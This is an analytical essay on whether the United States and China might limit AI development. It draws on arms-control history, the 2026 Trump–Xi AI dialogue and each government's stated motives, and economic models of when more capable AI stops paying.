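Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared for his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the hiding of weapons without also learning how he was protected. In captured recordings of meetings, Iraqi officials discuss this danger. But American leaders mostly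 took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which were hard to hide and took years to finish, but not armies or air forces. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so verifying a limit on military aircraft would have required inspectors inside the factories. British officials refused inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how small Britain's stockpiles were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

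During the Cold War, the United States proposed a freeze on strategic arms in 1964, but the proposal failed. A similar agreement succeeded in 1972, by which time satellites could count missile silos. Satellites were not enough to verify limits on intermediate-range missiles, which moved about on launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own secret plants. Talks on these missiles later succeeded with a narrower plan, in which a sensor at a single Soviet factory would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

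These comparisons are good evidence that inspection terms matter, but they don't isolate the effect. Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of missile talks, and he wanted an agreement more than his predecessors had. A government that dislikes a treaty can also use the risk of spying as an excuse to reject it. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. Their cases are therefore important, but the danger of inspections did not cause all of that spending.

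Historians also question whether rivals negotiate only to save money while keeping the balance of power unchanged. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. He argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to protect their joint dominance from challenges by other countries. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it at the lowest cost. Their reply is fair as long as the rival will accept inferiority, but the rival may refuse.

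### The price of a limit that is easy to check

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that a technology's civilian uses can make verification harder in two ways. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to examine more to find a violation. If the technology is also used in many parts of the armed forces and the economy, their inspections will expose more secrets.

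Inspections pose two problems for arms control on AI. Lamberth and Scharre note that a missile guided by AI can look the same as an ordinary one, and that a state could change its software as soon as the inspectors left. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, add that some digital weapons lose most of their value once the enemy knows about them. For example, a cyber weapon may stop working when a rival learns which flaw it exploits, whereas shells work just as well after a rival has counted them.

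One solution is to ban a broader category that outsiders can recognize. Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning all small armed drones instead of only those that choose their own targets, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missiles, not just nuclear-armed ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a more extreme possibility, that the powers of the 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Spies could easily have verified that ban, but it would have ruined a valuable industry, and Coe and Vaynman leave such bargains out of their model.

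A limit on all very large AI training runs would be easier to check than a limit on military ones, since inspectors would not have to work out what each system was for, but it would also reduce civilian income more. The less states can learn about each other's software, the more profitable activity they may have to give up to reach an agreement they can trust.

### What 128 treaties can show

Many treaties make no provision for verification, which is odd if verification is so important. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. From highest to lowest, an independent body checks compliance, states report on themselves and nobody checks, states can only raise concerns with one another, or there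 is no oversight at all.

The lowest level has the most agreements, nearly 40 per cent of the total. A heading in the analysis gives this figure as the share of regulated weapons, which is a different measure because several treaties can cover the same weapon. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a political choice, and in some cases it may have been a sensible one. The Washington Naval Treaty did not need inspectors, and a treaty on a weapon that nobody wants may not need them either. The team's classification also seems rough in places, perhaps because they did the work at a two-day research event. For example, they list the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks among the achievements of independent inspection, although each superpower used its own satellites to check the other's compliance.

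The dataset records what treaties provide, but governments with quite different motives can sign the same text, so it cannot show why they signed. It also leaves out failed negotiations, so it cannot show whether disputes over inspection prevented other agreements. Wan and colleagues think verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman argue almost the reverse, that good monitoring makes trust unnecessary. A researcher would need to compare successful and failed negotiations to decide between these views.

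### Has a major power ever given up something it could not replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Greenwood made a similar judgement about the United States in 1986, but theirs covers all major powers and adds the condition about substitutes. The American renunciation of biological weapons fits the claim, since nuclear weapons could deter the same attacks. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also fits, since it bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows long-range missiles based on the ground.

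CNAS offers two possible counterexamples, saying that the United States and the Soviet Union held back from anti-satellite weapons and from neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation. Neither example is convincing. Both countries tested anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War, and President Reagan ordered neutron warheads produced in 1981, though the United States did not station them in Europe.

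The ABM Treaty is a better candidate for an exception. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, later reduced to one, even though no other weapon could shoot down an incoming missile. But the defences of the time were unreliable, and each country could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Whether the treaty is an exception depends on whether deterrence counts as a substitute for defence.

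The halt to nuclear testing comes closest to a case of countries giving up a militarily useful technology. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992 and China in 1996, the year both signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosive tests. Computer simulations help maintain existing warheads, but they are a poor way to prove a radically new design. China gave up more by stopping, since it had carried out only about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. However, the treaty has never entered into force, and in October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered testing to resume. Both countries also already had working nuclear weapons, so they gave up improvements to those weapons and not the weapons themselves.

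These cases weaken the claim but do not refute it, partly because its wording nearly always lets a defender say that an abandoned weapon was not powerful or that something else did a similar job. The claim is still a useful warning for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues see only one multilateral approach with a strong precedent, in which the leading powers keep a technology, stop it from spreading and develop norms about its use. The United States and China could follow this approach to restrict other countries' AI, but it is a much weaker precedent for the two countries restraining each other.

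### Is AI harder to limit than nuclear weapons?

Dasdan compares AI with weapons that states have at least partly controlled and finds it worse in every respect:

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Civilian and military uses | Partly separable | Separable | Inseparable |
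| What inspectors can observe | Facilities | Materials | Nothing, since it is software |
| Effect on reputation | Taboo | Stigma | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time for diplomacy | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Pressure to develop | Military | Military | Military and economic |

The comparison is a helpful list of difficulties, but its ratings are one writer's judgements in a preliminary paper. Three of the eight rows (strategic value, separability and pressure to develop) largely repeat the point that AI is useful to both armies and businesses. The entry on biological facilities is hard to reconcile with Biopreparat, which hid weapons work behind civilian medicine for years. Dasdan himself says the Biological Weapons Convention has been largely ineffective because of verification failures.

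He also goes too far in calling AI unobservable. Software is easy to hide, but developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips, and Lamberth and Scharre consider restricting access to those chips a promising way to control AI. Dasdan expects this control to weaken as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Lamberth and Scharre share that concern, so the disagreement is mainly about how long controlling chips would remain useful.

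Dasdan's comparison also treats the value of a weapon as fixed. An earlier paper by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), can serve as a reply. Maas takes a more hopeful view of nuclear history, arguing that established norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised communities of experts can start arms control by changing how governments understand their own interests.

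There is some evidence that both norms and experts have encouraged restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are now nine. Norms may have helped limit the number, although American military protection gave several countries that could have built nuclear weapons a more direct reason not to. The evidence on experts is clearer. When American leaders proposed limits on missile defence at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, objected that defensive weapons save lives. American scientists had been telling their Soviet colleagues that a shield would only make the other side build more missiles, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. Cost and technical failure also pushed both governments towards the treaty, but the scientists had given a reason to regard a seemingly valuable weapon as a liability.

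AI researchers would need to persuade both governments that the most capable systems are a liability in the same way. They are in a weaker position than the physicists were, because they disagree more about the danger and many of them work for the companies that build the systems.

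## What reasons do the United States and China give and act on now?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but not to develop less of it. Both governments justify the talks mostly on security grounds, while money comes up mainly as a reason to refuse limits.

### What the two presidents agreed in September

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The seventh item in the Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next session in November, and a channel for communicating about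 AI incidents.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet describes the same dialogue and channel. The fact sheet calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is fair, since the hotline of 1963 helped leaders communicate in a crisis but did not limit any weapon.

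Neither government's text restricts the training of AI systems, and Trump had ruled out new limits before the talks began. He said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House, Xi asked for safeguards but also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. For China that could mean easier access to American technology, which Trump did not want to give. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he says the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its work to others.

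### What happened in Shenzhen

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who runs much of the administration's China policy, said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the new dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them.

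Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has only one sentence on AI, which reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against its safety risks and make sure that it always remains under human control.

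Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. This understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

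Even the scope of the Shenzhen understanding is uncertain. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first wording would forbid a ship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile, which some navies already allow because a human would react too slowly. The second might require only that a person approve the start of an operation. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The Shenzhen understanding is broader but has no agreed text.

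Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave few details. Published accounts of the summit do not mention a session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

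The presidents expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in December. In July the South China Morning Post reported that the United States had stripped down the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for that meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). Tariffs and chips are likely to come up, because the countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. It is less clear whether they will discuss any limit on AI.

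### The American reasons

Bessent's reasons for cooperating are about security. An AI incident in one country could harm the other, or one government could mistake an accident for an attack. The rule on military decisions probably has a security motive too. Its motive would be moral if American leaders thought a machine should never decide to kill, even if that put them at a military disadvantage, but Bessent did not make that argument in his reported remarks.

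The main American reason for refusing to slow down is also security. After Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). His claim is about the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first state to get the most advanced AI would be than the second. If the advantage is as large as Trump suggests, second place is worth little, and a leader would need a very good reason to risk first place. Bessent made a more defensive argument, saying that attackers were using Chinese models and that the best protection was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

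Trump also gave an economic reason, telling Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In the same remarks he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. This was softer than his position in September, though at the APEC summit he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

The two objections would rule out different limits. The economic objection allows limits that cost companies little, such as a rule about nuclear launches. The security objection depends on how a limit would affect the American lead, so even a rule that cost companies nothing could be unacceptable if it helped China catch up. Trump puts that lead at a year or more. In September he seemed to prefer keeping the lead rather than agreeing to a joint halt, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

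### The Chinese reasons

Chinese leaders also give security reasons for cooperating. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said after the September summit that the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*. China's security worries include the Communist Party's hold on power. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that uncontrolled misuse of AI could threaten political security, "ideological stability" and critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*.

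The Chinese foreign ministry used more moral language when it rejected a slowdown. On 14 September, a reporter asked its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about calls by American technology executives to slow AI development. Guo replied that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that countries should develop it openly and for everyone's benefit, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. He said that spreading "threat narratives" served nobody's interests.

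This moral argument for sharing AI works against restraint, because if poorer countries are entitled to AI's benefits, a halt that delays those benefits wrongs them. Xi had made a similar argument in November 2025, when he proposed a world AI organisation and called AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

The argument also suits China's position, because a country in second place would gain from a rule against technology monopolies. It would also gain from the principle of "fairness" that Wang set out in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), which he defined partly as not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". He was speaking about relations in general, but the United States has that kind of advantage in advanced chips. Chinese leaders may believe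 in the principle, but so far it has not required them to give anything up.

China's refusal to slow down is still a little surprising, because the country that is behind would seem to gain if the leader stopped. But a joint halt would also keep China from catching up. If Trump is right about the size of the American lead, China would be accepting second place for as long as the halt lasted.

| Government | Reason given | Used to support | Motive |
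|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Avoid accidents and misunderstandings | Cooperation | Security |
| United States | Stay ahead of China | Continued development | Security |
| United States | Protect trillions of dollars of value | Continued development | Economic |
| China | Prevent misuse and loss of human control | Cooperation | Security |
| China | Share the benefits with all countries | Both | Moral |
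| China | Make industry more productive | Continued development | Economic |

### What each government does about chips and industry

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the United States tightened its export controls on AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

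Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and drafted the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Bessent is therefore restricting China's computing power while building the dialogue with China. He sees no contradiction, since he treats safety and competition as separate subjects. Chinese officials may find them harder to separate, because the same chips train the models that the dialogue is supposed to make safer.

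Export controls are useful evidence about motives because they can reduce American companies' sales. The loss may be small while other customers want all the chips that Nvidia, the leading designer, can supply. Even so, the US government has put security ahead of income, at least for the best chips. It is less strict about older ones. Nvidia may sell its second-tier H200 chip to China under licence, and when Trump approved those sales in December 2025, he said the government would take 25 per cent of the revenue. He has since suggested that China could buy the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. This policy lets the United States profit from selling chips to China as long as it keeps its lead.

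Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If he is right about the reason, China is also making a sacrifice, because its developers are doing without better chips now so that the country will depend less on the United States later. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators have argued that further American controls would only speed up this drive for self-sufficiency.

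Both governments also have plans to spread AI through their economies. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance and promises to remove regulations and speed up the building of data centres. A month later, China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to have AI agents and AI-equipped devices in use across more than 90 per cent of the relevant markets by 2030. The American plan emphasises winning more than the Chinese plan does, and the Chinese plan puts more weight on adoption in factories and services, but both governments expect to earn more from AI in the coming years.

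Their alliances serve the same goal. Pax Silica, an American-led group with 26 signatories, tries to secure the supply chain for AI. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which opened in July, has 37 members and promises wider access to the technology. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, compares the two groups to the military blocs of the Cold War but points out that Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

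Military policy is harder to compare with the wording of the Shenzhen understanding. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. Neither policy formally conflicts with keeping a human involved, but a commander who must act within seconds may do little more than approve what the machine recommends. Liao thinks this will happen unless the two governments define which decisions people must make.

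### Did trade pay for the AI agreement?

Trump and Xi settled trade terms at the same meetings. In September they endorsed tariff reductions on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended the trade truce by two months. The White House said China would import at least 10 million tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. A reader could easily conclude that one government made trade concessions in exchange for the AI dialogue, which would make those concessions a side payment.

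The timing alone does not show that either the trade or the AI result depended on the other, because many of the same people handle both subjects. Economic officials discussed early warnings about AI threats in New York before the September summit, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The results would therefore have appeared together anyway. Better evidence would be a document or an official's account showing that one was conditional on the other, or a case in which a trade dispute stopped the AI talks.

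The November chip rule came close to being such a case. It worsened the economic dispute most relevant to AI just before the presidents met, yet by Bessent's account they still reached an understanding about military AI. This is some evidence against the idea that China was cooperating on AI in return for economic favours, though China may have been hoping to win concessions later. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thinks Beijing has to keep negotiating with friendly American officials before the Miami summit. China also has leverage, because its suspension of a ban on exporting minerals such as gallium and germanium to the United States was due to end in late November.

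Trade probably helped in a more general way. Both countries have an interest in keeping the truce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they may want to start with easy subjects to show results and build trust. He was talking about farm trade, but a telephone line for AI incidents is easy in the same sense. If the wish to protect trade made the presidents more willing to set one up, that was an economic motive for good relations, which is much weaker than an economic motive for building less AI.

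### The appeals for a ban or a slower pace

Campaigners have tried to persuade both governments to go further. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition, appeals to all three motives. It warns that people could become economically obsolete, and it also mentions lost freedom and dignity, human extinction and threats to national security. People could sign it without agreeing on which danger mattered most, which helped it attract supporters as different as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

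Neither government adopted the prohibition. Ten days after the statement appeared, Xi promoted his world AI organisation at the 2025 APEC summit. The United States was already rejecting attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. A ban has some support in Congress. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Her position is far from government policy, though Britain's abolitionists were also a minority.

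In 2026 the language of the appeals shifted from prohibiting AI development to pacing it. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers and more international cooperation, so that safety work could keep up with the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the general idea. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, Amodei also argued that the United States should keep its lead and tighten controls on exports of AI technology to China.

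Amodei's appeal rests mainly on two kinds of security. Everyone would be safer if developers kept control of their systems, while an American lead would make Americans feel safer and the Chinese feel less safe. The argument for an American lead may help win over American politicians who worry about China, but it makes the argument for control much harder to make persuasively in Beijing, where Global Times, a state newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Guo replied about threat narratives two days after the essay.

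Trump urged the companies not to slow down, according to Vesti.bg. Investors seem to have expected a slowdown to be costly, since NDTV Profit linked the executives' appeal to falls of up to 7 per cent in the shares of chip companies such as Micron and Intel. Trump and Xi announced a dialogue later that month, but it was not a response to Amodei, because the planned talks had been reported in July.

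### Which motives the record supports

There is little sign that either government has an economic motive for restraint. Neither says that more capable AI would make its country poorer, and both have based industrial policy on the assumption that it would make them richer. There is also little evidence of a moral motive. Chinese officials often speak of obligations to humanity, but they do so to argue for more AI, and neither country has accepted a loss for the sake of foreigners or future generations.

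Security concerns explain what the two governments have agreed, but the agreements require so little of either government that they are weak evidence of how strong the motive is. Even a government only slightly worried about accidents would want a telephone line. Their policies on chips are better evidence, because security and income conflict there. The United States restricts sales of the best chips, and China appears to prefer worse chips of its own to dependence on American ones.

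This is a reason to doubt that falling profits alone would end the race. If new AI systems stopped adding to national income, Trump could no longer object that regulation would destroy trillions of dollars in value. But he could still believe that whoever wins SI wins, and he or a successor might keep funding the race as governments fund missiles.

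## When would bottlenecks, price competition or lost wages stop capability from paying?

A more capable AI system can bring three economic gains: profit for the company that developed it, income for the country that uses it, and a rise in that country's income relative to its rival's. It can bring one of these without the others. If a developer gives a model away and American and Chinese firms use it equally well, both countries get richer, but the developer earns nothing and neither country gains on the other. If the developer instead sells the model at a high price to American firms only, it may make a large profit. American income may then rise by less because fewer firms can afford the model, but all of that rise is a gain on China.

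Investors care about the first gain and finance ministers about the second. A government that fears a rival has most reason to care about the third, because relative income affects which country can afford more weapons. AI could therefore stop being profitable for an AI company's shareholders while the United States still gained from it.

Official forecasts of the national gain from AI are modest so far. The Congressional Budget Office expects American output in 2036 to be 1 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, according to Fortune (2026). That is worth several hundred billion dollars, but an economy growing at 2 per cent a year adds as much in six months.

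### Weak links

Machines could become astonishingly good at many tasks while the economy barely speeds up. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain this with a model that works as follows:

1. Producing anything requires many tasks, and production stops if one of them is missing.
2. A firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.
3. Machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in every American industry the two economists examined, so firms hand over more tasks as time passes.
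4. The tasks that people still do become weak links, which limit output however good the machines are at everything else.

How tightly a weak link binds depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how easily producers can make up for too little of one task by doing more of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential. Now suppose that machines began to do some group of tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. If *s* is the share of the economy that those tasks account for, output rises by the factor

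(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the power is 1 and the factor is 1/(1 − *s*). Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 per cent. The gain would come once, and growth would then return to its old pace. Similarly, if software takes 2 hours of a 100-hour job, making it instant still leaves 98 hours of work.

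Jones and Tonetti also consider what would happen if machines took over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. With σ at one half, output would rise by 50 per cent. The formula gives these gains for other values:

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 per cent of the economy) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

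The two economists prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, they report a gain of 18 per cent from free cognitive work, although their formula gives nearer 19. They base their choice on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Those studies mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, but σ should be lower than these estimates because the firms studied could also shift whole tasks to machines.

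The formula assumes that the remaining tasks get no extra workers or equipment. In this example, AI frees a third of the economy's resources. If all of them could do equally useful work elsewhere, the other tasks would expand by half, and output would more than double (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 when σ is one half). The size of the gain depends heavily on whether displaced workers find new work.

Jones and Tonetti run two simulations in which firms automate more and more tasks over time, including some research tasks. In one, machines keep improving at the pace seen in the American private sector since 1950. Growth rises slowly to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. In the other, every industry behaves like the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some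 essential tasks always need people.

The difference comes mainly from the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, which is 1.7 per cent in the first simulation and about 4 per cent in the second. If every task is eventually automated, their approximate formula implies that growth becomes explosive when this rate exceeds about 1.75 per cent. The historical rate is just below that threshold, so a small acceleration could change the long-run outcome, though the effect might take many decades to show.

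Weak links would stop capability from paying only if some essential tasks stayed human permanently. Jones and Tonetti suggest that running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night might be such tasks. If people kept 5 per cent of tasks and machines did the rest infinitely well, output would end up about 3.6 times as high with σ at 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at their jobs, which they guess is 0.5 per cent a year. Better AI would add nothing more to a country's income, but only after output had more than tripled.

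The usual objection is that AI may also automate the weak links. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that companies have strong incentives to aim research at the tasks holding them back, whereas in the model new ideas help all tasks in a fixed pattern. The model also leaves out digital workers, which a firm could add much faster than human ones, and it does not separate ideas that improve AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up its own development. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

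The measurements behind the simulations are also rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved hardly any faster than people across the private sector as a whole.

The historical record is a reason for caution about predictions of sudden growth. American income per person has risen by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist (2026) suggests that the country may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at that pace. AI could likewise just sustain that pace for the next few decades. But none of the earlier inventions could do most of the work of inventing, so this record is weaker evidence about AGI than about the systems firms use now.

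### Price competition

When a task becomes cheap, a smaller share of the economy's income tends to go to whoever performs it. For example, computer owners received about 4.3 per cent of private business income in the United States in the late 1990s. Computing power has grown enormously since then, but its price has fallen even faster, and the share is now about 3 per cent, according to Jones and Tonetti. Because the economy has grown, that smaller share is still more money than owners received then, but customers kept most of the benefit.

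Suppose a new AI model costs 12 to train and 5 a year to run, and saves its users 30 a year. While the model has no rivals, the developer can charge 25 a year, earning 20 after running costs and leaving users with 5. If a competitor then releases an equally good open model, which anyone can download and run, the price falls towards 5, so users keep 25 and the developer earns nothing. The total benefit is 25 a year in both cases. To recover the training cost, the developer needs a lead of 12/20 of a year, or just over seven months. If imitators arrive sooner, the developer loses money on the model, but the country still benefits from it.

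Prices have fallen quickly enough to make this a serious possibility. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that the cheapest model able to match GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. But imitators do not fully catch up. In September 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 58 on an index of AI ability kept by the research firm Artificial Analysis, while the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46 for its latest open model, according to SiliconANGLE. A customer who wants routine documents summarised may not care about the gap, but one with a hard engineering problem may pay a great deal for the better model.

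Developers might keep little of what AI is worth. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. American firms kept innovating throughout that period, so a small share can be enough to motivate innovation if the total value is large.

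Open models also weaken the economic case for coming first. If users in both countries can download the same model within months, the country in second place gets much of the productivity gain without paying for the training. It misses the export profits, but those may be small once prices fall. The winner's income advantage could then be slight even if AI transformed both economies. A government that wanted to keep a lead could discourage open releases, but that would make AI more expensive for its own firms.

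### Lost wages

Workers are also customers, and a company that replaces them with AI reduces what they can spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing firms may keep doing this even when they all see that it will hurt them.

In a hypothetical industry with seven equal firms, a worker earns 100 and an AI system can do the same job for 80. A displaced worker makes up 30 of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other 70 on the industry's products. Replacing the worker saves the firm 20 but costs the industry 35 in sales. The firm bears only a seventh of that loss, or 5, so it gains 15 while its six competitors lose 30 between them. All seven firms have the same incentive to automate, and when they all do, each ends up 15 worse off for every job it has automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma among the firms, so discussing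 the problem doesn't help them avoid it.

The result depends on the price of AI. If the system costs 30 rather than 80, each firm saves 70 per job and still loses 35, so owners gain even when every firm automates, although workers still lose. In this simple case, where every job is equally easy to automate, automation reduces profits only when AI is not much cheaper than people.

Highly competitive firms can still automate too much when AI is cheap and each further job is harder to automate than the last. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that when AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, with the same spending habits, these firms automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit. By the model's equations, the excess leaves their profits the same as they would have been with no automation.

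That would give companies a reason to want a joint limit, but it does not show that a country would become poorer. In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the industry's products, and every firm produces the same amount however much it automates, so weak demand lowers prices rather than output. In a whole economy, owners may use the money they save on wages to build factories or buy other people's goods. And if displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, demand would rise and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting pay losses.

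Financial firms took up the argument about demand in February 2026. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by Citrini Research and Alap Shah, described a scenario in which unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent and share prices fall 38 per cent by June 2028, according to Fortune (2026). The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that measured output cannot surge while total demand collapses, because somebody has to buy what the economy produces. A lasting contraction would require wages to fall with no compensating rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand. This is a good answer to the idea that output could boom without buyers, but it doesn't rule out a slump in which output falls too.

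*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) describes how automation could cause a slump. Automation moves income from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to rich owners of capital, who save much of it. Consumption falls, so firms expect weak sales and invest less. Output then drops even though the economy could produce more than before.

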